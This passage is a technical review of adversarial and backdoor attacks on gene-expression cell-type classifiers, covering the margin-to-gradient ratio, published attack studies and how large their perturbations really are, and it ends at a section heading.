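# Why neural classifiers of biological data are easily fooled: input dimension, decision boundaries or data noise

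## Cell-type classifiers and the three explanations

A cell-type classifier is a model that predicts a cell's type, such as B cell or monocyte, from the activity of its genes. Biologists rely on these classifiers because one dataset may contain thousands or millions of cells, and labelling them by hand is slow and experts may label the same cell differently, as Vashagh and Vashagh note in *CohortHijack* (2026). Some classifiers compare a cell with lists of genes characteristic of each type. Others are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples how genes relate to cell types.

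A classifier can be accurate on ordinary data and still change its answer after a small, well-chosen change to the input. Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, later found it in all five cell-type classifiers they attacked. The three competing explanations are that the data may have so many measured features that tiny changes add up, that similar cell types may lie very close together, and that the network may have fitted noise that an attacker can exploit. One ratio connects all three: the classifier's lead for its chosen class, divided by the rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead.

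### From molecules to class scores

Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) counts RNA molecules per gene in individual cells. The laboratory isolates each cell in a well or droplet, captures its messenger RNA, copies it into DNA and tags the copies with a barcode that identifies the cell. Luecken and Theis explain in *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (2019) that each count stands for one molecule that the procedure captured, copied and sequenced. A zero can therefore mean either that the gene was silent or that the procedure missed its RNA. Raw tables often cover more than 20,000 genes.

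The usual teaching example is PBMC3k, a set of 2,700 blood cells from one healthy donor. Satija Lab's *Set up the Seurat object*, a tutorial for the analysis package Seurat, removes genes found in fewer than three cells, which leaves a table of 13,714 genes. The second cell in the table yielded 4,903 molecules from 1,352 genes, so about 90% of its entries are zeros. Six of the molecules came from MS4A1, a marker gene for B cells, and none came from CD3D, a gene typical of T cells. The tutorial groups the cell with the B cells.

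Before counts reach a classifier, normalisation divides each one by the cell's total, multiplies by 10,000 and takes the logarithm of one plus the result. For MS4A1 in the second cell, this gives ln(1 + 10,000 × 6/4,903) = 2.58. The division corrects for some cells happening to yield more molecules than others, but it assumes that all cells started with equal amounts of RNA, and Luecken and Theis recommend more elaborate methods for most mixed samples. *Preprocessing and clustering*, a tutorial for the Python package Scanpy, scales cells to the dataset's median total instead of 10,000, so the same cell has different coordinates in the two pipelines.

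The analyst then keeps the genes that vary most from cell to cell. "Housekeeping" genes hardly vary and mask the biological signal, according to the review *Bioinformatics perspectives on transcriptomics*. Seurat keeps 2,000 genes by default; Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) kept 2,500 in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*. Vashagh and Vashagh kept up to 1,500 and compressed them into 40 principal components, which are weighted sums of genes. The analyst therefore largely determines the input dimension, the number of features the classifier receives.

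The last step in Seurat's workflow is scaling, which shifts and stretches each gene's values so that their mean across cells is 0 and their variance is 1. A change of 1 then means one standard deviation of that gene, which can be a very small amount of RNA. For example, suppose a gene has one molecule in 1% of cells and none in the rest, and all cells are sequenced as deeply as the one above. One molecule has a log value of 1.11 and the gene's standard deviation is 0.11, so going from no molecules to one raises the scaled value by ten units. An attacker who shifts this gene by 0.1 moves it a hundredth of that distance, although a real count can only change by whole molecules.

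The neural network that Fievet and colleagues built shows how a profile becomes a label. It has a layer of 128 units, a layer of 64 and an output for each cell type:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

z = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here x is the cell's processed profile, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and z holds one score per type. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier predicts the type with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss L = −log p_y, where y is the labelled type. With 2,000 input genes, the first layer would have 256,000 weights. Fievet and colleagues first trained on 100 cells per type, or about 900 cells for the nine types in PBMC3k. With so few cells and so many weights, the network can easily fit chance features of the sample.

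### Perturbations, norms and two attacks

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the input, with one entry per gene, that alters the classifier's answer but not the true class. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change's size. For example, if an attacker raises CD3D by 0.3, leaves a second gene unchanged and lowers MS4A1 by 0.4, then δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

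- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered genes: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one gene: 0.4.

Lowering MS4A1 alone by 0.5 gives the same Euclidean distance by changing fewer genes, with a larger change in a single gene. The norms differ much more in realistic tables, where a shift of 0.1 in each of 2,000 genes measures 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 4.5 in ℓ2.

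Two attacks from image research dominate the work on cells. Both need access to the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For each gene, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as that gene's value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so the value of every gene with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε.

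Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where the projection Π moves the profile back to the nearest permitted point. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a third step in the same direction would carry a gene to 0.6, and the projection resets it to 0.5. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from up to 100,000 random points around the same picture and reached nearly the same loss each time. They concluded that other attacks based on gradients would hardly do better, though their tests covered images only.

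Neither formula includes any biological constraints. In the B cell above, nine in ten genes have a value of zero, so decreasing any of them would give a negative amount of RNA. An attacker who wants possible profiles has to make the projection keep every value at or above zero.

### The smallest change that succeeds

The margin is the gap between the score of the chosen class c and that of the runner-up r: m(x) = z_c(x) − z_r(x). The answer flips when the margin drops below zero. For a small change, the margin behaves almost like a straight line:

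m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ, with g = ∇m(x)

The attacker wants g·δ to be as negative as the budget permits. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice moves every gene by ε against the sign of its entry in g. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute entries, which is ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the best choice points directly opposite to g, and the margin falls by ε‖g‖₂. Setting the fall equal to the margin gives the estimate:

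smallest ℓ∞ change ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₁

smallest ℓ2 change ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₂

The norm in the denominator is called the dual of the norm that limits the change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this ratio. The attack computes the ratio for every rival class and takes the smallest value, because the class with the second-highest score may not be the easiest to reach. For example, a class that scores 1.0 below the predicted class, with a gradient norm of 2, is 0.5 away, while a class that scores 1.2 below, with a gradient norm of 4, is only 0.3 away.

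The ℓ0 norm has no such formula. If a gene's expression value can change without limit, changing any single gene with a non-zero weight can flip a linear classifier's prediction, so the number of altered genes means little unless the size of each change is capped.

A linear classifier with four genes shows the arithmetic. Let a positive margin mean "B cell" and a negative one "T cell", with

m(x) = 1.0x₁ − 1.0x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄

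where x₁ is MS4A1, x₂ is CD3D, and x₃ and x₄ are two other genes. A cell with x = (1.0, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has a margin of 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.5. The gradient is the list of weights, so ‖g‖₁ = 3.0 and ‖g‖₂ = √2.5 = 1.58. The smallest ℓ∞ change is 1.5/3.0 = 0.5: the attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.5, raises x₂ and x₄ by 0.5, and the two classes tie. The smallest ℓ2 change is 1.5/1.58 = 0.95. An attacker confined to one gene would have to move MS4A1 or CD3D by 1.5.

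Multiplying every weight by ten scales the margin and the gradient equally, so the ratio of margin to gradient stays the same, and a large margin alone does not prove that a classifier is hard to fool. With only two classes, FGSM already follows the best ℓ∞ direction, because the loss rises exactly where the margin falls. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the directions towards all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, so FGSM can miss the shortest path to a decision boundary.

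The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but neural networks are nonlinear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. That result does not come from biological data, but it is a good reason to treat a ratio from a single gradient as a first guess. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead recompute the gradient after each step until the label changes, which gave perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's on image networks. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label, so a weak attack makes a classifier look harder to fool than it is.

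### Dimension, similarity and noise in one ratio

Each explanation changes a different part of the ratio. The four-gene example can illustrate all three if x₃ and x₄ are genes whose expression does not differ between B and T cells in the population, and whose weights came from chance differences in the training sample.

| Classifier and cell | Margin | ‖g‖₁ | Smallest ℓ∞ change | ‖g‖₂ | Smallest ℓ2 change |
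|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four genes, as above | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| 100 more genes, each with weight +0.05 or −0.05 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| Four genes, cell near the boundary | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| No weight on x₃ and x₄ | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.99 |

Higher *dimension* enlarges the denominator. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for images that if the limit on each feature stays fixed while the number of features grows, many negligible changes add up to one large change in the score. In the second row, each of the hundred added genes has little effect on its own, but together they cut the necessary change per gene by more than half. The Euclidean distance hardly changes. The row also assumes that the margin stays at 1.5, which experiments would need to test.

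If dimension is the main cause, a smaller change per gene should be enough to fool a classifier with more input genes, even between types as different as B cells and T cells. The attack should make small changes to many genes. Random changes of the same size should do little harm because they mostly cancel. In the second row, a coordinated shift of ε lowers the margin by 8ε, while shifts of ε with random signs typically move it by about 1.7ε in either direction. Robustness tests that corrupt genes at random, such as the random knock-outs in *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026), therefore give little information about the worst case.

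*Similarity* between classes shrinks the numerator. In PBMC3k, Fievet and colleagues cite B cells and CD4 T cells as distinct, and two kinds of monocyte as similar. If closeness to the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie) is the main cause, classifiers should be easiest to fool on similar pairs of cell types and on cells with small margins. Attacks should mostly change a cell's predicted type to the most similar one, and dropping genes should help little as long as the two types remain close.

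*Fitted noise* gives uninformative genes weight in the gradient. In the example, x₃ and x₄ supply a third of ‖g‖₁ but carry no information about the cell's type, and removing their weights raises the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools the network from 0.5 to 0.7. If noise is the main cause, attacks should rely heavily on genes that do not separate the types in new data, and more training cells or cleaner labels should make the network harder to fool. Networks trained on different samples should also fit different noise, so an attack designed for one should often fail on another.

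Evidence from images counts against the last prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that one altered picture often fools many networks trained on different subsets of the data, and they argued for linearity and against overfitting partly for that reason. But their networks for handwritten digits learned from 60,000 pictures. A cell-type network may learn from 900 cells, so the case for noise is stronger there. The explanations are also compatible, since each added gene increases the input dimension and gives the network another opportunity to fit a chance pattern in the data.

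### Whether the altered cell is still a B cell

All of this assumes that the true class has not changed. Anyone can check this in a photograph. Mądry and colleagues choose the permitted changes to images to capture which images look alike to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues add that a common digital image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a smaller change should not affect the right answer where classes are well separated.

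Neither argument transfers well to cells. Nobody can recognize a B cell by looking at 2,000 expression values. Counts are also coarse. The smallest possible change to a silent gene in the example cell, from zero counts to one, raises its log value from 0 to 1.11. The nearest equivalent to camera precision would be the variation between repeated measurements of identical cells, which Luecken and Theis describe as inherent in every step from capture to sequencing.

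Researchers have used plots as a substitute. Sadria and colleagues plotted simulated cells with UMAP, which places similar cells near each other on a plane. They accepted an ε between 1 and 1.2, which lowered accuracy but left the clusters intact, and judged 3.2 too large because the clusters degraded. Because they had scaled their data, an ε of 1 may allow a change of a full standard deviation in every gene, far more than 1/255. Fievet and colleagues compared UMAP plots and heatmaps before and after their attacks. An intact plot shows that a group of cells still clusters together, but this is weak evidence of the cells' type, and Satija Lab warns against drawing biological conclusions from such plots alone.

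The labels in PBMC3k come from the same expression values that the attacker alters. Analysts group the cells by expression and name each group according to its marker genes. The number of groups depends on a setting for which the Seurat tutorial recommends values from 0.4 to 1.2 in datasets of about 3,000 cells. If the classifier labels an altered cell as a T cell, and repeating the grouping also places it among the T cells, the "fooled" classifier agrees with the procedure that produced the labels. Some tools also adjust a cell's label to match its neighbours, and Vashagh and Vashagh changed such labels just by removing other cells from the dataset.

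Deciding whether a changed label is wrong takes judgement, as a case from Fievet and colleagues shows. When they switched on the gene ICAM1 in a cluster of B cells, the marker-based classifier scType relabelled the cluster as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels. Every other gene kept its B-cell value, which is a fair reason to call the new label wrong. According to the description of their software on GitLink, a single-gene attack is a fault when the gene has no known biological role in the change of cell type. This working test is sensible, but it depends on what biologists know about the gene.

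Models that read genetic sequences raise the problem in another form. *SafeGenes* (2025) includes attacks on the latent space of such models, their internal numerical representation of a sequence, and an altered representation need not correspond to any real sequence. The true class is certain only in theoretical work, where a known rule fixes it. In *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, Vilucchio and two colleagues (2025) can therefore isolate the attacks that leave the true class unchanged. They derive that models become more vulnerable to these attacks as they become more overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters relative to their data.

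This doubt does not affect the three explanations equally. An attack through genes that carry no information about cell type does not change the true class, almost by definition. An attack that slightly shifts hundreds of informative genes from values typical of naive CD4 T cells towards those of memory cells may produce a profile that a biologist would call a memory cell, in which case the classifier is right.

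## What attacks on gene-expression classifiers have found

Few researchers have attacked classifiers of gene expression, and none of the main studies were designed to compare dimension, similarity and noise. Most of the evidence comes from three of these studies. Fievet and colleagues attacked five kinds of cell-type classifier, Sadria and colleagues attacked neural networks with FGSM and PGD, and Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, attacked models that detect cancer and COVID-19. A neural network can resist large changes to a single gene and still fail when an attacker shifts every gene at once, so the results don't support simply ranking neural networks as the least robust.

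### Five classifiers on four datasets

Fievet and colleagues used PBMC3k and three larger datasets. AXILLA10k holds 10,623 cells from a breast-cancer metastasis in a patient's armpit lymph node, and LIVER10k holds 10,016 cells from one in a patient's liver. KIDNEY10k holds 10,790 cells from the fetal kidneys of six donors. They used about half of each dataset for training and the other half for testing.

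The five classifiers reach their labels in different ways:

- scType scores each cell against a database of marker genes and gives the cluster the most frequent type.
- CHETAH compares cells with a labelled reference dataset, working through a hierarchy of types.
- scAnnotatR trains one support vector machine (SVM) per cell type, a model that looks for the widest gap between two classes. It reads only a short list of genes that best separate the types.
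- scRF is a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on the label.
- scMLP is the neural network with layers of 128 and 64 units.

At each branch, the random forest tests a random subset of genes, whose size is the square root of the number of input genes. The subset had 117 genes for PBMC3k and 181 for KIDNEY10k, so the full inputs had about 13,700 and 32,800 genes, respectively. Many pipelines keep far fewer, about 2,000 variable genes.

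The three main attacks each target one cluster of cells. The single-gene and cluster-based gradient descent attacks try to change the cluster's label, while the max-change attack alters as many genes as it can without changing the label. All three need only the classifier's output, so they also work on models such as random forests, which have no useful gradient.

### Changing one gene

The single-gene attack searches for genes that can flip a cluster's label on their own:

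1. It divides the genes into 100 groups, or about 137 genes per group in PBMC3k.
2. It changes all the genes in one group and runs the classifier again.
3. If the label changes, it keeps halving the group until it has isolated a single gene that is enough.

Testing 20,000 genes one at a time would take about 55 hours, while this search can find a vulnerable gene in under 20 minutes. However, it can miss a vulnerable gene if other genes in the same group cancel its effect, because the label then stays the same and the search moves on. The counts below are therefore minimums.

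Fievet and colleagues tried changes of very different sizes. The mildest raises a gene's expression by five deciles. A moderate one sets it to its 1st or 99th percentile, which imitates switching the gene off or on. The most extreme adds or subtracts 100,000 times the largest value in the dataset. The table gives the number of successful attacks across the nine cell types of PBMC3k.

| Classifier | Up five deciles | 1st or 99th percentile | 100,000 times the maximum |
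|---|---|---|---|
| scType (markers) | 7 | 185 | more than 1,500 |
| CHETAH (hierarchy) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR (SVM) | 0 | 6 | 80 |
| scRF (random forest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP (neural network) | 0 | 0 | about 200,000 |

The network's 200,000 failures look alarming, but they all come from values that no cell could have. With 13,714 genes, nine cell types and two directions of change, the attack had 246,852 possible successes, and about four in five of them worked. (The count also confirms that the network read the whole table, because an input of 2,000 genes would have allowed only 36,000.)

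In their conference summary, Fievet and colleagues explain the contrast with the tree-based models. A decision tree tests whether a gene's value is above a threshold, so increases beyond that threshold make no difference. A neural network multiplies the value by its weights. Suppose the largest value in the dataset is 5, and the attack therefore adds 500,000 to one gene. Even if the margin changes by only 0.00001 for each unit of that gene, the attack moves it by 5, which is more than enough to flip many predictions. The attack can therefore use almost any gene with a non-zero weight. Fievet and colleagues recommend filtering out impossible values before classification, which would stop this attack.

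Within the range of real expression, no single-gene change in this test could alter the network's label. The marker-based classifier, scType, was much more fragile. When Fievet and colleagues ran it on the whole of PBMC3k, they found an average of 11.9 ways to change a cluster's label by switching on one gene, ranging from 0 for platelets to 40 for the most vulnerable cell type. One would expect this from a classifier that bases each label on a few markers.

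### Changing nearly every gene

The max-change attack tests for the opposite failure, a label that stays the same when it should change. It first alters all genes in a cluster. If the label changes, the attack splits the genes into smaller sets and combines those it can alter without affecting the label. It returns the genes it had to leave unchanged, which Fievet and colleagues call the cluster's signature. If the signature is very short, the classifier ignores almost all of the cell's gene expression.

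scType continued to label a cluster as naive B cells after the attack had switched on all but nine genes. CHETAH kept its label for the malignant cells in LIVER10k with every gene at its 99th percentile. Raising every gene by five deciles left the random forest's label unchanged in three of four example clusters, one from each dataset. In the fourth, the podocytes of the kidney, the attack had to spare 7,183 genes. Every classifier, including the network, had some combination of cell type and modification for which the attack could alter all the genes without changing the label.

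Given these results, the random forest's perfect score against single-gene attacks is a strength only if the model still responds when the biology changes. A model that barely responds to its input is hard to fool by altering that input, but it may also fail to detect that a cell has changed type.

### Adding up small changes

The cluster-based gradient descent attack (CGD) comes closest to the attacks from image research. It works through the genes in order of how well they separate the clusters:

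1. It nudges one gene and measures how the scores of the current label and the runner-up respond. This estimates the gradient without access to the network's weights.
2. It moves the gene in the direction that favours the runner-up. It skips cells in which the gene has no effect and cells that already have the runner-up's label.
3. It classifies the cluster again and stops if the runner-up has won. Otherwise it goes on to the next gene.

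The attack changes a gene with value x by α|x| + ε, where α and ε are settings. The first term scales with the gene's expression and the second is fixed. With both settings at 0.5, a gene at 0 moves by 0.5 and a gene at 2 moves by 1.5. Here ε applies to a single gene in a single step, and the attack can change any number of genes.

Fievet and colleagues attacked both the SVM and the neural network on the same four clusters. The table gives the number of genes each attack altered before the label changed.

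| Cluster | SVM, α = ε = 0.5 | Network, α = ε = 0.5 | Network, α = ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells (PBMC3k) | 10 | 151 | 3 |
| Smooth muscle cells (AXILLA10k) | 17 | 2,121 | 43 |
| Mesenchymal cells (KIDNEY10k) | 20 | 1,109 | 55 |
| Macrophages (LIVER10k) | 28 | 1,806 | 65 |

At the moderate setting, the attack on the network had to alter between 15 and 125 times as many genes as the attack on the SVM. The comparison is not exact, because the two attacks mostly changed the clusters to different labels, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

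The network's two columns fit the linear estimate of the margin fairly well. Raising both settings from 0.5 to 10 makes each change 20 times larger, and the attack then needed between a twentieth and a fiftieth as many genes. It would have needed a twentieth if only the total change mattered. The further reduction probably comes from the order of the genes, since the attack starts with those that separate the clusters best and a short attack ends before it reaches the weak ones.

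The largest steps, however, are hard to interpret as biological changes. With the normalisation described earlier, no log value can exceed 9.2, the value when all of a cell's molecules come from one gene. Adding 10 to a silent gene's value would exceed that limit. If the classifier received scaled values, a step of 10 could correspond to as little as one extra molecule from a rarely expressed gene.

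Fievet and colleagues conclude that some models fail after large changes to a few genes and others after tiny changes to hundreds, but that "the sum of modifications did not differ drastically". This is roughly true when comparing the network's two settings, but not when comparing the network with the SVM. At the network's moderate setting, the changes to 151 genes total at least 75 in each fully altered CD8 T cell. For the SVM to match that, its ten genes would each have to change by 7.5, which would require expression values of about 14. The gap is wider in the other three clusters.

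### Whether neural networks are especially easy to fool

These results are evidence against the idea that neural classifiers are easier to fool than other kinds, at least for an attacker who wants to alter few genes. But they do not show that the network is robust.

The SVM received a short list of the most informative genes, so every altered gene had a good chance of affecting its prediction. The random forest and the network received nearly all genes, and the attack needed about the same number of changes to fool each of them. In a test on one type of monocyte in PBMC3k, with α and ε at 1, CGD altered 4 genes for scType, 9 for the SVM, 290 for the random forest and 296 for the network. Fievet and colleagues distinguish selective from unselective models, and in this test the forest and the network were both unselective. The two are not equally fragile in general, though, since the forest's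 performance dropped only slightly when the attack tested 4,000 genes with α and ε at 10.

CGD is also a poor attack on a network. It orders genes by differences between clusters, while an attacker with access to the weights would start with the genes that affect the margin most. Fievet and colleagues acknowledge that CGD changes any gene with even a marginal influence, and they suggest requiring a minimum gradient. Their gene counts for the network are therefore upper limits, and a better attack might need far fewer genes. They did not include FGSM or PGD in the comparison.

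The choice of norm matters even more. Suppose one classifier reads 20 genes with weights of 0.1 and another reads 2,000 genes with weights of 0.005, each with a margin of 1. If the attacker can move each gene by 0.5, the first classifier flips after 20 genes and the second after 400. If the attacker can move all genes at once, the first flips at a shift of 1/(20 × 0.1) = 0.5 per gene and the second at 1/(2,000 × 0.005) = 0.1. The second classifier is therefore 20 times harder to fool by number of genes but five times easier by size of change. The adverSCarial results could reflect this trade-off, but Fievet and colleagues did not measure the smallest shift that works across all genes.

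Neither the network nor the random forest changed its prediction when the attack could only multiply the expression values of up to 500 genes, not add to them. Multiplying a value at or near zero barely changes it. Most entries in these tables are zeros, so successful attacks probably depend heavily on adding expression to genes that were silent in the cell.

### FGSM and PGD on cells

Sadria and colleagues used an attack across all genes, which adverSCarial lacks. They began with data from SERGIO, a program that simulates gene expression from a network of genes that regulate each other. In simulated data, the type of every cell is known before the attack. The dataset had 2,700 cells, 1,200 genes and nine cell types, and a neural network classified the cells with 98.2% accuracy.

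FGSM and PGD then lowered the accuracy to as little as 30%. Sadria and colleagues describe testing the original network on 5,400 cells, half of them perturbed and half clean. But a network that is 98.2% accurate on clean cells would score at least 49% on that mixture, even if it got every perturbed cell wrong. The 30% must therefore be the accuracy on the perturbed cells alone, or on some other set with few clean ones.

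The attacks also worked on real data. PGD sharply reduced the accuracy of a network trained on 18,231 cells from the developing mouse hippocampus, with 3,001 genes and 14 cell types. FGSM did the same to a published network for human brain cells, which covers 13,944 genes and 75 cell types, and performance fell on every type. SingleCellNet uses a random forest, but FGSM and PGD need gradients, so Sadria and colleagues replaced the forest with an SVM to attack it. The SVM also lost much of its accuracy on mouse lung cells. The depth or complexity of neural networks alone would not explain that result.

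Sadria and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model is trained on perturbed cells with their correct labels. Accuracy on the simulated data rose to almost 100%. The benefit remained when they removed 75–85% of the cells from three of the nine types, so the method did not depend on having many examples of every type.

Such a complete recovery may overstate how robust the retrained network is. Sadria and colleagues used the original network to generate the perturbed cells, then retrained on them. If they tested the retrained network on perturbations made for the original, they showed only that it could handle the kind of attack it was trained on. A proper test would compute new perturbations against the retrained network.

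Another weakness of FGSM for this purpose is that it uses the correct label to calculate the direction of the change, so cells tend to move in a direction specific to their type. A retrained network could learn to recognise the type from the perturbation itself, and larger perturbations make this easier.

### How large a budget of 1 is

The budget that Sadria and colleagues chose, between 1 and 1.2, is very large if each gene has a variance of 1. With a budget of 1, FGSM shifts each of the 1,200 genes by 1, which moves the cell a Euclidean distance of √1,200, or about 34.6. That is about as far as a typical cell lies from the average of all cells, because the gene variances add up to 1,200. With a budget of 1.2, the cell moves 41.6, while two cells picked at random are typically about 49 apart.

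The fall to 30% accuracy shows that the network fails under a large, coordinated shift, but it is little evidence of whether an imperceptible one would be enough. The original results on images were so surprising because imperceptible changes were enough to fool the networks.

The intact UMAP plots are not evidence that the changes were small, because UMAP depends on the distances between neighbouring cells. If an attack adds the same vector to every B cell, the distances among the B cells stay the same, however long the vector is, and the plot can show the same compact cluster in much the same place. FGSM adds nearly the same vector to every cell of one type whenever the network's gradient has similar signs across those cells. A plot that falls apart is still good evidence that a change was large.

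Fievet and colleagues used the max-change attack to switch on all but 27 genes in the B cells of their PBMC3k test set, and they still describe the arrangement of clusters on the UMAP plot as comparable. Max-change attacks of this kind wiped out the altered cluster's pattern on heatmaps, which show the expression values themselves. A more direct check would compare the size of the perturbation with the distance between cells of the same type.

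### Detecting cancer and COVID-19

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi studied classifiers that predict diagnosis rather than cell type. Their first dataset has 18,673 samples with 2,881 genes each, labelled as cancer or normal tissue. They describe it as single-cell data, but it comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas and related projects, which measured whole pieces of tissue. The second has 50,000 lung cells with 2,000 genes each, taken from 19 people who died of COVID-19 and seven controls. Here the label comes from the patient's diagnosis, so altering a cell's expression profile can't make the original label wrong, which avoids much of the circularity of cell-type labels.

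They trained a random forest, XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) and three neural networks designed for images, for which they folded the list of genes into a rectangle. Their own attack, FIMBA, has four steps:

1. It collects samples that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. For each sample under attack, it finds the most similar of these errors.
3. It ranks the genes by SHAP values, which estimate how much each gene contributes to a prediction.
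4. It moves the top-ranked genes most of the way towards their values in the misclassified sample.

This attack needs access to data but not to the model's gradient. Its altered values lie between those of two real samples, which makes them more plausible than the output of FGSM. But if the attack changes enough genes, the result is nearly a copy of a sample the classifier already misclassified. Eventual success is therefore almost guaranteed, so the number of genes the attack has to change is more informative than whether it succeeds.

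Altering any single gene did little damage, but the damage grew steeply once the attack had altered about 400 genes, or 14% of the genes in the cancer data and 20% in the COVID-19 data. The tree-based models stopped getting worse at 500–600 genes on the cancer data and at 800–1,250 on the COVID-19 data, while the accuracy of the neural networks kept falling. This plateau agrees with what Fievet and colleagues saw in tree-based classifiers. However, random values in randomly chosen genes caused the tree-based models to fail badly.

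Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also ran four existing attacks. FGSM and Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) use gradients. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and the pixel attack changes only a few input values. The table shows accuracy on the COVID-19 data after each attack.

| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost | ResNet | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
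|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | – | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Auto-PGD | – | – | 0.1% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| ZOO | 97.4% | 99.2% | 91.6% | 78.2% | 88.9% |
| Pixel attack | 97.9% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 96.8% |

The gradient attacks destroyed the networks' accuracy, while the pixel attack did much less harm. This matches adverSCarial, in which the network withstood realistic changes to single genes but failed when many genes changed together. The allowed changes were again large. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi scaled each gene's values to between −1 and 1, so their ε of 0.5 allowed every gene to move by a quarter of its range. For example, a gene whose log values run from 0 to 4 could shift by 1.

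The table's 32.3% accuracy for the vision transformer under Auto-PGD looks wrong, because Auto-PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM under the same budget, and FGSM reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Auto-PGD probably did not find the best perturbation.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also argue that FIMBA is hard to detect. They treat the gene values as a signal and compare its frequency spectrum before and after the attack. On the cancer data, the similarity (where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.9 for FIMBA and below 0.01 for random changes. But the spectrum depends on the order of the genes in the table, which is arbitrary. The measure can detect crude tampering, but a high similarity doesn't show that a profile is biologically plausible.

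### Changing a label without touching the cell

An attack can make some pipelines mislabel a cell without altering that cell's data. Vashagh and Vashagh studied classifiers that combine the prediction for a cell with those for its 25 nearest neighbours. They used logistic regression and a linear SVM, neither of which is a neural network, and targeted cells that had been labelled correctly but with low confidence.

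On Paul15, a dataset of developing blood cells from mice, removing a random 5% of the other cells changed 1.6% of the SVM's target labels. Removing 5% from among the cells that shared the target's label changed 17.4%. A search for the most damaging removals changed 24.3%, and successful attacks typically removed 0.64% of the cells. PBMC3k was more stable, and removing 5% of its cells changed at most 5.7% of labels. No labels changed when Vashagh and Vashagh switched off the neighbours' votes.

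The weakness here lies in the voting step, so it does not help decide whether dimension, similarity or noise explains a network's response to its input. Tests of those explanations should use the classifier's own prediction, before neighbours or clusters have corrected it, to avoid mixing two sources of error.

### Foundation models

The newest cell-type classifiers are foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer, which learn general patterns from large collections of cells, often millions, and are then trained further for a specific task. Most published security research on them concerns backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model gives a chosen label whenever the input contains a certain pattern. The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which change only the model's input.

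*Unveiling potential threats* describes a backdoor in scGPT. The attack took cells equal in number to 5% of a human pancreas training set, set their low expression values to zero, randomly changed the others and relabelled the cells as pancreatic polypeptide cells. *OmicsDefense*, presented in 2026, filters out such poisoned samples and reduced backdoor success by an average of 98.7% across seven foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer. Neither result shows how a model trained on clean data responds to a small change in a cell.

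*Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, a 2025 preprint, reports that adding random noise to 20% of the cells in a myeloid cell dataset lowered accuracy by 11% for scGPT and 8% for Geneformer. Because the noise was not designed to fool the models, these figures do not measure the worst case. Evasion attacks on single-cell foundation models still appear to be rare. *RobustCell* (2026) introduces a framework for attacking and defending gene-expression models, which may help fill this gap.

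Part of the difficulty is that FGSM and PGD can't work directly on the expression values given to scGPT or Geneformer. scGPT sorts these values into bins, and Geneformer ranks a cell's genes by their normalised expression. A change too small to move a gene into another bin or alter the ranking has no effect on the model, so the gradient these attacks need is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could instead estimate the effect of larger changes from the model's outputs, as CGD does, or target the model's internal representation. *SafeGenes* takes the second approach with models of genetic sequences, adding learned numerical prompts that shrink the gap between the predictions for a normal sequence and a variant. In a single-cell model, too, the altered representation might not correspond to any real cell.

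## How the number of input genes affects the size of an attack

An attack that can change every input gene at once, like the one Sadria and colleagues used, has one more value to change for each gene added to the input. The extra genes make the classifier easier to fool only if its weights don't shrink too quickly as the input grows. The effect also depends on which norm is used to measure the attack's size.

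### Adding up the weights

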